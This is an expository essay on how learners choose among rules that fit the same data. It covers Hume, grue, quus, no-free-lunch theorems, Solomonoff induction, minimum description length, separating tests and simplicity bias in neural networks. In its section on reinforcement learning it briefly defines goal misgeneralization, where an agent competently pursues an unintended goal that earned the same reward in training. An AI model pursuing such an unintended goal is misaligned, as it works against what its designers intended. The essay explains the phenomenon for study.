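# Which rule a model learns when its data fits several rules, and how far simplicity explains the choice

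## Why examples never settle on one rule

Inductive inference is the step from a finite number of observed cases to a rule that also covers unobserved ones. People do this when they learn what a word means, and machine-learning systems do it when they learn to label images or continue a text. A finite set of cases always fits more than one rule, so something besides the cases must explain which rule a learner ends up with.

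Two different rules both fit the sequence 1, 2, 4 exactly. If each term is double the one before, the next term is 8. If the terms follow the formula 1 + n(n+1)/2 for n = 0, 1, 2, 3, the next term is 7. This formula arises in geometry, where it gives the largest number of pieces that n straight cuts can make of a pancake.

Infinitely many other rules also give 1, 2, 4. The product n(n−1)(n−2) equals zero at n = 0, 1 and 2, and equals 6 at n = 3. Adding any multiple k of it to the doubling rule gives 2ⁿ + k·n(n−1)(n−2), which still starts 1, 2, 4 but has 8 + 6k as its fourth term. That term is 14 when k = 1 and 7 when k = −1/6, and a suitable k will produce any other number. Observing the fourth term fixes k, but adding a multiple of the longer product n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3) then changes the fifth term without changing the first four, and the same method works for any finite number of terms. Some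 rules that were not constructed for this purpose also match doubling for several terms before departing from it. When every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the largest possible number of regions inside is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but 31 for six.

Data is *underdetermined* when two or more rules fit it equally well but disagree on other cases. For example, the rule 2n + k(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) gives 2, 4, 6 as the first three terms for any value of k, but the fourth term is 8 if k = 0 and 14 if k = 1. Most people would immediately reject the rule with k = 1, and they may be right to, but the three terms give them no grounds for doing so.

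### Bread, emeralds and addition

The philosophical version of this problem is much older than machine learning. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), Hume asked why anyone who has eaten nourishing bread expects the next loaf to nourish too. He looked for an argument leading from the proposition that past bread nourished to the separate proposition that similar bread will. The argument cannot come from logic alone, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. It cannot come from experience either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, and using one to support that assumption is "evidently going in a circle". Hume concluded that this inference, which everyone makes, does not rest on reasoning, though he did not advise anyone to stop making it.

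Hume questioned whether we can expect a pattern to continue, and in the 1950s Nelson Goodman added the question of which pattern to expect. He defined a thing as *grue* if it is green and first observed before some future time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. But the first emerald observed after t would be blue if all emeralds are grue. The principle that the future resembles the past doesn't help us choose between the two descriptions, because the future would resemble the past under either one, only in a different respect. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) put Goodman's point in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, even if we were assured that induction is justified, we still wouldn't know how to do it.

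Goodman argued that whether "green" is a simpler word than "grue" depends on the vocabulary one starts from. Suppose a speaker's basic words are "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if observed before t, otherwise green). That speaker has to define "green" as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise, so "green" becomes the word with a date in its definition. Simplicity therefore has to be measured relative to a language. Kolmogorov complexity, the standard mathematical measure, also depends on a language, because it is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs a given object.

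Adding an instruction to the examples may not settle which rule a learner follows. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) described a pupil who has learned to write number series on instruction and has passed tests on numbers up to 1000. Told to continue the series "+2" past that point, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012 and, when corrected, protests that this was going on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because they fit the pupil's rule as well as the teacher's. Wittgenstein suggested that this pupil naturally understands the instruction as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000".

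In 1982, Saul Kripke named the deviant rule *quus* and defined it as the function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 in all other cases. Suppose a person has never added numbers as large as 57. Every sum they have computed fits quus as well as plus. Asked for 68 + 57, a follower of plus answers 125 and a follower of quus answers 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person's past makes it true that they meant plus all along. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that this question is metaphysical, because the sceptic grants perfect memory and arithmetic but doubts that there is anything definite to remember.

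An experimenter can test whether a person or a program follows plus or quus by asking for 68 + 57. An answer of 125 eliminates quus, but it doesn't eliminate a rule that first differs from addition at a million, and no finite list of questions eliminates every such rule.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a formal version of this doubt. If we give equal weight to every possible way of labelling a set of cases, every learner has the same average accuracy on the cases it has not seen. With two possible labels, that accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as random guessing.

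Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the proof idea with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tasted six kinds and knows which were tasty. The other two can be tasty or not in four combinations, all consistent with the six tastings. Whatever the learner predicts for these two, it gets both right in one combination, one right in two combinations, and neither right in the last, so its average accuracy across the four is one half. This holds however the learner makes its predictions, so a learner that follows the majority of past bowls has the same average accuracy as one that goes against it.

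In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines two scientists choosing among learning methods. The first uses cross-validation, which means testing each method on data held back from it and keeping the best performer. The second runs the same tests but keeps the worst performer. Across all possible problems, with each win or loss weighted by its size, the second scientist does as well as the first. Wolpert argues that the preference for cross-validation therefore rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down, though he does not suggest following the second scientist.

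Only one of these two claims holds up as a claim about actual learning, namely that a learner needs an *inductive bias*, something that makes it favour some rules over others that fit its data equally well. In the oatmeal case, the six tastings leave four combinations open. A learner that makes a prediction about the other two bowls has settled on one of these combinations, and the tastings can't determine which. A learner with no preference among the four could only repeat what it knew about the six bowls. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a version of the theorem that doesn't use averaging. For any procedure that takes in only data, there is a situation in which it does badly while another such procedure does well. Better engineering therefore can't remove the need for a bias, although a bias can suit its circumstances well or badly. One candidate is a *simplicity prior*, which gives simpler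 rules more weight before any data come in.

The other claim, that all learning methods are equally good, depends entirely on the equal weighting. That weighting is a strange assumption because it treats the label of each unseen case as a coin flip, independent of everything observed, so no number of examples could teach anyone anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore read it as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. Wolpert does not recommend the assumption either and treats it as a mathematical tool. In his view, a learner's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on.

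Those problems look far from random. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that nearly all possible labelings are patternless. Their formula implies that fewer than one in 500,000 random strings of bits has a description even 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Real data compress much further. When they used trained networks to encode the labels of standard image collections, the encodings were so much shorter than the raw labels that they could reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were uniformly random. Because patternless labelings dominate an average over all labelings, that average gives little information about problems with regular labels.

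Wolpert fairly replies that showing the world is non-uniform does not show which learner to use in it, because one also has to say *how* the world departs from uniformity. Goldblum and colleagues answer that real data have short descriptions, which gives a plausible reason why preferring regular rules tends to work. But this preference does not determine the next term after 1, 2, 4. Doubling gives 8 and pancake-cutting gives 7, both rules are highly regular, and a world full of regularities contains plenty of each. When several regular rules fit, finding out which one a particular learner has adopted takes an experiment on that learner.

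### Networks and how they acquire rules

Many of the learners in such experiments are *neural networks*, which are functions built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a fixed non-linear operation, and passes the result on. The weights determine what the network computes, and there can be many of them. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion adjustable parameters.

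*Training* adjusts those weights. A program compares the network's output with the desired output, measures the difference as a single number called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over the training examples, often millions of times. A large language model is a network trained this way on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. *Fine-tuning* trains an already trained network further, usually for a much shorter time, on examples of a particular task.

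In *prompting with examples*, the user gives a language model a few solved cases followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text with its weights unchanged. In *reinforcement learning*, a system, or agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward instead of example answers to copy. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more probable. Rewards, like labels, can fit more than one rule. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal that earned the same reward in training as the intended one.

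A *random seed* is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the order of the examples and the starting weights. The starting weights are normally small random numbers because units that all began at zero would remain indistinguishable during learning (Pietsch, 2026, *Words as Difference Makers*). Two runs on the same data that differ only in the seed can learn different rules. A single run is therefore weak evidence about which rule a type of network tends to learn, so careful experiments repeat the training with several seeds.

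Pietsch also gives a small example of underdetermination in text. Suppose a model's only data are a sentence stating that the English *word* "dog" translates to the *German* "Hund", and another stating that the English *token* "cat" translates to the *French* "chat". Three things changed along with the answer: "word" became "token", "dog" became "cat", and "German" became "French". Any one of these changes, or any combination, could be responsible for the change from "Hund" to "chat". Pietsch proposes that narrow layers inside a network force it to compress, and so to learn something simple, perhaps by treating the three words as one expression. That may be right, but a rule that uses only "German" and "French" is also simple, and the proposal gives no way to predict when a network would learn one rather than the other.

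### The separating test

The standard way to find out which rule a learner has acquired is to train or prompt it on data that fit rules A and B equally well, then give it a *separating test*, a set of new cases on which the two rules give different answers.

The post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes. Each text is in Spanish or English, and is either computer code or prose. The training data contains only two of the four combinations: Spanish code, which belongs to class 1, and English prose, which belongs to class 2.

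| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | Training: class 1 | Test |
| **English** | Test | Training: class 2 |

Language and text type are perfectly correlated on the training diagonal, so a classifier can get every training example right by using either. The other diagonal separates them. If the classifier puts Spanish prose in class 1 and English code in class 2, it has been going by language. If it does the reverse, it has been going by text type. It can also put both in class 2, as though class 1 required Spanish *and* code, or both in class 1, as though either feature were enough. The two untasted bowls of oatmeal left open the same four possibilities, and here too the training data fit all four. In practice each cell holds many texts, so the result is a proportion and may not match any of the four patterns exactly.

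A useful check is to train on Spanish prose against English code and test on the two original combinations. If the classifier follows language because language is generally the stronger feature for it, it should do so here too. If it doesn't, the particular combinations mattered.

Experimenters can also loosen the perfect correlation by degrees. Lovering and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, sort their examples into the same four cells, according to which of two features is present. One feature always predicts the label, and the other, spurious feature usually occurs with it. They then vary how many training examples contain only the spurious feature, each of which is evidence against relying on it. They measure how much of this counter-evidence a model needs before it follows the right feature, which shows how strong the model's preference is as well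 as which feature it prefers.

The design works for other learners with little change. For a person, the training data may be a few terms of a sequence; for a prompted language model, some solved cases in the prompt; for a reinforcement-learning agent, episodes in which two goals earn the same reward. However, the design cannot separate rules that the experimenter has not thought of. A classifier that detects accented letters could give the same answers in all four cells as one that recognises Spanish, and the experimenter would need Spanish texts without accents to tell them apart.

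## The theory of choosing the shortest description

Testing whether learners prefer simple rules requires a measure of simplicity. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed much the same measure, now called Kolmogorov complexity. We can use it to work out exactly what a learner that favours short descriptions would do when several rules fit its data, but it is less helpful for deciding whether that learner would be right.

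### Program length as a measure of simplicity

Fix a programming language U and write |p| for the length of a program p in bits. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million alternating zeros and ones have a low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because a program can hardly do better than contain the flips and print them.

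Solomonoff turned program lengths into probabilities. Imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for every bit. Any particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and any particular 60-bit program with probability 2⁻⁶⁰. The *Solomonoff prior* of a string x is the total for all programs whose output begins with x:

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every p whose output begins with x.

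No program in the language may be the beginning of another, which keeps the programs' total weight from exceeding 1. The probability that the symbol a follows x is P(xa)/P(x). Programs whose output contradicts the observations drop out of the sum, and the rest keep their relative weights. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents this as combining Occam's preference for simple explanations with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits.

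Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves a limit on how much worse this method can predict than any one of the rules it averages over. A predictor's *log loss* is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so a correct prediction made with certainty loses 0 bits and an even guess loses 1 bit. A predictor that averages over many rules, giving one of them weight w, can lose at most −log₂ w bits more than that rule would, because the average is at least w times the probability the rule gives the data. If a 60-bit program generates the sequence, the total extra loss is at most 60 bits, however long the sequence runs.

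### Equal fit leaves only length

Suppose rule A takes 20 bits to describe and rule B takes 60. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior weight by the rule's likelihood, which is the probability the rule gives to the observed data D:

weight(A | D) / weight(B | D) = [2⁻²⁰ × P(D | A)] / [2⁻⁶⁰ × P(D | B)].

If the two rules fit the data equally well, P(D | A) = P(D | B), so the likelihoods cancel and the odds in favour of A are 2⁻²⁰/2⁻⁶⁰ = 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion to one. For any two rules that fit equally well, with lengths L(A) and L(B), the odds are 2^(L(B) − L(A)).

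Adding more cases on which A and B agree does not change the ratio of their weights, because each case multiplies both weights by the same number.

The guarantee on total loss doesn't ensure a correct prediction on the first case where the rules disagree. Suppose that B is true, and that A and B agree on a long run of cases before they differ on one. A learner that weighs only these two rules gives B's answer to that case a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁰, so it is almost certain of the wrong answer and loses 40 bits at once. This loss is within the 60 bits that the guarantee allows. The learner will be right from then on, because the case has contradicted A.

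### When more data can outweigh length

The *minimum description length* principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, applies the same idea to rules that fit imperfectly. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain its two-part version as a message. Alice wants to send Bob the labels of some cases whose inputs he already has. She sends a rule H, and then whatever Bob needs to recover the labels with the rule's help. The total length is

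L(H) + L(D | H), where L(D | H) = −log₂ P(D | H),

and MDL selects the rule with the smallest total. A total of T bits corresponds to a weight of 2^(−T) in the Bayesian calculation, so the shortest message and the heaviest rule coincide.

Suppose again that A takes 20 bits to describe and B takes 60, but that A fails on 0.5 per cent of cases while B never fails. Alice can repair A by listing the cases where it fails. Identifying one case among 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 8 bits, and identifying one among 1,000 takes about 10.

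| Data | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 cases, A fails on 1 | 20 + 8 = 28 bits | 60 bits |
| 1,000 cases, A fails on 5 | 20 + 50 = 70 bits | 60 bits |
| Any number of cases, A fails on none | 20 bits | 60 bits |

With 200 cases, the description is shorter if Alice uses rule A and lists its failure as an exception. With 1,000 cases, it is shorter if she uses rule B. This holds even if she encodes A's exceptions more efficiently, because sending the five positions as an unordered set takes about 43 bits, which still leaves A's description 3 bits longer than B's. The exceptions take more bits as the data grows, whereas B's additional 40 bits are fixed, so B's description must eventually be shorter.

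The last row describes underdetermined data. A has no exceptions there, so the totals are 20 bits for A and 60 for B, whether there are ten cases or ten million. Only cases on which the rules disagree can change which rule is chosen, and the number needed depends on the gap between the rules' lengths. Given 1,000 cases, an MDL learner keeps A if four are counterexamples, though A's total is then shorter by only a fraction of a bit, and switches to B if there are five. Lovering and colleagues' method of gradually adding counterexamples could therefore measure the length gap if the learner followed MDL.

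Applying the two-part formula to a neural network requires a code for its weights, and the result depends on how precisely the code records them. Yang, Shi and colleagues avoid coding the weights by using a *prequential* code, in which Alice sends Bob the labels in batches. Both train identical networks on the labels sent so far, and Alice encodes each new batch using the current network's predictions, so she never sends any weights. The regret is the number of bits this takes beyond what the finished network would need, and it serves as a measure of the network's complexity. On two standard image collections, the correlation between regret and generalization error was above 0.9. This supports description length as a guide to performance on new images from the same collection, but it doesn't test which of two equally accurate rules a network learned.

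### The choice of programming language

All these lengths depend on the language. The *invariance theorem* limits the dependence: for any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof is that any V program will run in U if a V interpreter written in U is put in front of it. The interpreter has the same length for every V program, and the same argument works with U and V swapped.

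*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses Lisp and Python as an example of two languages in which the lengths of a string's shortest descriptions differ by at most a constant. The constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reproduces a passage in which Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so he considered the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* practically unique.

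A difference of a few hundred bits is negligible in a description of *War and Peace*, but it could easily reverse a comparison between a 20-bit and a 60-bit rule. Goodman's grue emeralds are an example. Suppose a basic colour word takes 5 bits, and the construction "X if first observed before t, otherwise Y" takes 30 bits plus its two colour words. In a language where "green" and "blue" are basic, "green" takes 5 bits and "grue" takes 40. In a language where "grue" and "bleen" are basic, those lengths are swapped. Every emerald seen before t fits both rules, but the 35-bit difference makes the odds 2³⁵, or 34 billion, to one for green in the first language and for grue in the second.

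Observing more emeralds doesn't change the gap between two rules that both fit. After a million green emeralds it is still 35 bits, in favor of whichever rule the language makes shorter. The theorem makes the constant small only relative to a complexity that keeps growing, and this gap doesn't grow. More generally, Sterkenburg writes that the ratio between the probabilities two such priors give to a particular sequence "can be literally anything". Solomonoff induction does succeed in the long run even with a terrible choice of language, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, but for emeralds the long run includes those first observed after t, about which the two rules disagree.

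Measuring whether a language with "grue" as a basic word is needlessly complicated requires another language. In practice, people roughly agree on which languages are reasonable, and that agreement is useful, but it comes from outside the theory.

Sterkenburg observes that every predictor corresponds to some description-length function, so every learner prefers simple rules by some measure. Saying that a learner prefers simple rules is therefore informative only if the researcher fixes the measure of simplicity before looking at what the learner chose.

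### Shortest descriptions are out of reach

No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But this program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the complexity of the string it printed would be below a million bits, which is a contradiction. Writing down a short description of a string proves that one exists, but there is no general way to prove that nothing shorter does.

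Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable too, and Sterkenburg gives a simple form of an argument by Hilary Putnam that shows why. For any computable predictor, we can build a computable sequence by calculating the predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1 at each step and writing down a digit to which it gave at most one half. The predictor never does better than guessing on this sequence, so a predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence can't be computable. Solomonoff's predictor can be approximated with limited resources, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that different approximations do not always converge on the same predictions, so they lose the universality that made the predictor attractive.

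Researchers therefore also study descriptions that a computer can unpack in reasonable time. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, define two main versions:

- Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps.
- Levin's Kt(x) is the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t (rounded up) for a program p that outputs x in t steps, so doubling the running time costs as much as one more bit of program.

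Taking running time into account can make a longer program count as simpler than a shorter one. A 100-bit program that needs 2⁵⁰ steps scores 150 on Levin's measure, while a 130-bit program that needs 2¹⁰ steps scores 140.

With a time limit the problem becomes computable, since one can run every short program for t steps, but it probably doesn't become practical. *Meta-complexity* is the study of how hard it is to determine an object's complexity. One of its standard problems, MINKT, is to decide whether some program of at most s bits outputs x within t steps. A yes answer is easy to check by running the program, but finding the answer seems to be hard, because an efficient method would break pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator quickly stretches a short random seed into a long string. Its output has a short, fast description, whereas nearly all truly random strings of that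 length have none, so the method could tell them apart. Goldberg and colleagues state that if secure one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, no polynomial-time algorithm solves MINKT.

It would therefore be surprising if training a network were a general method for finding shortest descriptions. Finding them may be much easier for restricted kinds of data, and networks may well favour short descriptions there. But the rule a practical learner finds depends both on which rule is shortest and on the learner's search procedure, which the ideal theory leaves out.

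### Whether the simpler rule is likelier to be true

None of this shows that short rules tend to be correct. The proof of Solomonoff's guarantee requires only that every computable rule gets some positive weight. The theorem would still hold, with different constants, if convoluted rules got the greatest weights. Sterkenburg concludes that it is not clear what Occam's razor adds to the explanation of why the method works.

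Another defence of simplicity doesn't need a prior that favours it. As *It's all in your head* (2026) recounts, David MacKay argued in the 1990s that Bayesian reasoning penalises complicated models automatically, because they spread their probability over more outcomes. A flexible model that could accommodate any of 16 outcomes gives each a probability of 1/16. A rigid model that predicts only one outcome gives it a probability of 1, so if that outcome occurs, the evidence favours the rigid model by a factor of 16. This is a good reason to trust a theory whose narrow predictions came true. But it doesn't favour plus over quus, since both made a definite and correct prediction for every sum so far.

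The most convincing argument for short rules is that there are few of them. At most 2²⁰ rules, about a million, have descriptions of exactly 20 bits. A rule that is wrong on more than 1 per cent of cases has less than a two-in-a-billion chance of getting 2,000 independent cases right. The chance that any of the million rules is that bad and still fits all 2,000 cases is therefore below 0.2 per cent. If a 20-bit rule fits, it is very probably accurate on further cases of the same kind. But the calculation uses only the number of rules, so the same guarantee would hold for a list of a million very complicated rules if someone wrote it down before seeing the data.

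*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses this kind of reasoning to justify a preference for simplicity. The theory measures the *capacity* of a class of rules, which is its ability to fit arbitrary labels. Straight lines can divide three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways, but they can't divide any set of four points in every possible way, so their capacity is limited. When a class has limited capacity, performance in training is a reliable sign of performance on new cases. A designer who wants this assurance has to use a simple class, or accept a worse fit in exchange for a rule from a simpler class. This advice doesn't assume that the truth is simple. However, the designer has to choose the classes and their order, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one choice over another.

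This justification is harder to apply to modern networks, which generalize well without obviously following the advice. In a 2017 experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones, and ordinary networks still learned them almost perfectly. The class of functions these networks can learn therefore does not have low capacity, yet the same networks do well on new images when trained on the real labels. The usual explanation is that training selects a simple function from all those that fit.

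Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that this explanation leaves a gap. Researchers identify a property that training favours, such as small weights, smoothness or a short description, call it simplicity, and then treat the preference as good because Occam's razor recommends simplicity. But the classical theorems connect generalization to the simplicity of a class of functions, while the new explanation is about the simplicity of individual functions. Functions that look simple individually can form a complex class. Each curve sin(αx) has a single adjustable number α, but the class of these curves has infinite capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to generalization. Showing that networks prefer simple functions therefore only partly explains why they succeed.

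The best reply is that such a connection exists once one fixes a language, and that real data make it useful. Goldblum and colleagues combine a standard bound with a prior based on program length. With probability at least 1 − δ, a function h trained on n examples satisfies

error on new cases ≤ training error + √[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K(h) is its complexity in a prefix-free language. A network that one could compress to 10,000 bits after training on 50,000 examples would, with 95 per cent confidence, have an error rate at most 26 percentage points above its training error. At 1,000 bits the margin would be 8 points. The raw number of weights doesn't matter if the network compresses well.

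Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that bounds of this type are tight only when functions that fit the data happen to be compressible, which is an assumption about the problem. For an existing network, anyone can compress the network, count the bits and calculate the guaranteed margin without assuming that the truth is simple. The assumption matters when one asks why compressible functions fit so many real tasks.

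Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three explanations for why preferring simple rules might work: the world may be simple, people may collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it, or the helpful structure may exist only in particular domains. They cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of a common type of network was nearly optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to tables of data. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks designed for images could nevertheless compress the labels of tables about advertising clicks and airline delays. These findings are compatible, because a bias can be much better than guessing and still be far from the best available. Together they suggest that many kinds of data share some regularity, but that no single preference suits them all equally well.

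### A shortest rule that fails outside its training data

All of these guarantees concern new cases from the same source as the training cases. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, examine what happens to an MDL learner when the source changes. Their learner returns the shortest rule that agrees with every training example. If the true rule f has a description of |f| bits, then after n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

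error ≤ (|f| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

If f is a 60-bit rule, 10,000 examples are enough to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the learner's error is below half a per cent. The guarantee doesn't require the learner to find f. If a 20-bit rule also fits the examples, the learner returns that rule instead, and the guarantee still holds. More examples that fit both rules would tighten the guarantee without changing which rule the learner returns.

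Yang, Li and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fits all the training data and is shorter than the intended rule. In one of their examples, the intended rule accepts strings of one or more zeros followed by the same number of ones. The training data are all strings of up to four symbols, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts only those two strings makes no mistakes in training and can be shorter than a rule that compares the number of zeros and ones, but it wrongly rejects 000111. Repeating the short strings in training would not help, but adding strings of up to 100 symbols would, because a list of all fifty qualifying strings would be longer than the counting rule.

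Their main theorem concerns language models that solve a problem in steps. In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, the model writes all its intermediate steps into one growing text and can read all of it. A *recursive* model opens a separate text for each subproblem, reads only that text while solving it, and passes back only the answer. Suppose the correct next step depends only on the current subproblem. Suppose also that some rule that reads the whole text fits the training data and is strictly shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the subproblem. Then the shorter rule handles at least one training subproblem correctly in its original context but wrongly when that subproblem appears alone.

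If the shorter rule gave the same answers with the surroundings removed, it would be a fitting rule that needs to read only the subproblem. But it would also be shorter than the shortest such rule, which is a contradiction. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a learner can also end up with a context-dependent rule when two rules tie in length.

Yang, Li and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with single-digit answers. The training examples had worked solutions of up to 595 tokens (words or symbols). On new expressions within that limit, the chain-of-thought and recursive models both scored at least 99.6 per cent. When solutions were 1.25 to 1.5 times the limit, the recursive model scored 99.3 per cent and the chain-of-thought model 24.5 per cent. Beyond five times the limit,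 the recursive model scored 76.4 per cent and the chain-of-thought model 9.7 per cent, about the same as guessing a digit.

The contrast fits the theory, but the theorem describes an ideal learner that always finds the shortest rule, while these networks learned by gradually adjusting their weights. Longer solutions also put symbols at positions absent from the chain-of-thought model's training data, so the fall in accuracy alone does not show that the model had learned a shorter rule.

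The chain-of-thought model could represent the right rule. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that such a model can imitate a recursive one with only a constant-factor increase in size. However, the model's access to the surrounding text made additional rules available, some shorter than the right one. Hiding that text removes those rules, but the designer has to know beforehand which information the intended rule doesn't need.

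## Random and trained networks as samples from a prior

Even before training, a neural network is more likely to compute some functions than others, though it does not search for the shortest program that fits its data. Researchers can measure this bias by drawing every weight at random, recording which function the network computes, and repeating. This is the equivalent for networks of Solomonoff's prior, which comes from writing programs by tossing coins.

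Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, defined the *parameter-function map* as the relation that assigns to each setting θ of the weights the function f_θ that the network then computes. Random weights turn this map into a prior over functions:

P(f) = the probability that randomly drawn weights θ give f_θ = f.

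A simple example is a single unit with two binary inputs that outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b are each −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, there are 27 settings and 16 possible functions. Twelve settings give the function that always outputs 0, and four give the function that always outputs 1. Eleven other functions get one setting each. The remaining three get none, including XOR ("exactly one input is 1"), which a single unit cannot compute with any weights.

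Now suppose the training data contain two cases: the output is 0 when both inputs are 0, and 0 when both are 1. Four functions fit. Of the 27 settings, 14 agree with the data, and 12 of those always output 0, so a random setting that fits has an 86 per cent chance of being the constant function. In general, for any function f that fits the training set S,

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit. As with the 20-bit and 60-bit rules, equal fit leaves the prior to decide.

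### A ceiling on the probability of complex outputs

The toy unit favours constant functions, but that alone doesn't show that larger networks favour simple ones. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a bound for a much wider class of maps. If one feeds random inputs to such a map, the probability of an output x satisfies, approximately,

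P(x) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(x) − b),

where K̃(x) is a computable estimate of Kolmogorov complexity and a and b are constants that depend on the map. For a network the "input" is the setting of the weights and the "output" is the function.

The bound comes from describing an output by its position in a list of all outputs, ordered from most to least probable. At most 1/P(x) outputs can be at least as probable as x, so stating the position of x takes about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. A program that contains the map can rebuild the list, look up that position and print x. Hence K(x) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + c, where c covers the description of the map, and rearranging gives P(x) ≤ 2^(c − K(x)). When c is small, a very complex output therefore can't be very probable. If the map takes a long description, c is large and the bound is useless. For a neural network c is small, because the architecture takes only a few lines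 of code, however many weights it has.

The bound is only an upper limit, and simple outputs can have probabilities far below it. A map that copies its n-bit input gives every output the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ, including the string of all zeros. Valle-Pérez and colleagues note that the theory describes the form any bias will take but doesn't prove that a map is biased. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* gives conditions for expecting bias: a simple map, a large number of outputs, and many more inputs than outputs. The copying map doesn't meet the last condition. Nobody has yet determined in general which systems have the bias. The examples listed in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, including protein shapes, financial time series and neural networks, are empirical findings.

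*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* adds that outputs with probability P(x) far below the ceiling come from unusually simple inputs. An input can be described by its output x and its position in a list of the inputs that produce x. With 2ⁿ inputs in all, this description takes about K(x) + n + log₂ P(x) bits. If P(x) is 2²⁰ times smaller than 2^(−K(x)), each input that produces x has a description about 20 bits shorter than n. Fewer than one input in 500,000 has a description that short, so randomly chosen inputs rarely produce such outputs.

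Some simple functions can still be missing altogether. The same study enumerated all 2²⁴ (about 17 million) weight settings of a single unit with seven binary inputs and counted how often each function occurred. Parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, takes only one line to describe, but it cannot occur because it is the seven-input version of XOR, which a single unit cannot compute.

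### Boolean functions of seven inputs

A string of 128 output bits, one for each possible seven-bit input, specifies a function, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded the resulting functions. They measured each function's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv method, which divides the string into stretches that do not appear earlier in it and counts them.

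Unlike the earlier studies, the study by Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the bias. Valle-Pérez and colleagues had found an exponential preference for simple functions in networks of *ReLU* units, which replace negative numbers with zero, but the preference hardly depended on how they drew the weights. This made it hard to show that the preference, and not some other property of the network, made it generalize. Mingard and colleagues used *tanh* units, which squash every number into the range from −1 to 1, and varied the spread σ_w of the random weights. Larger weights push tanh units towards their extremes, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the preference for simple functions weakens. ReLU units behave differently because doubling their input doubles their output. If a ReLU network has no constant terms, scaling up all its weights doesn't change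 its classifications.

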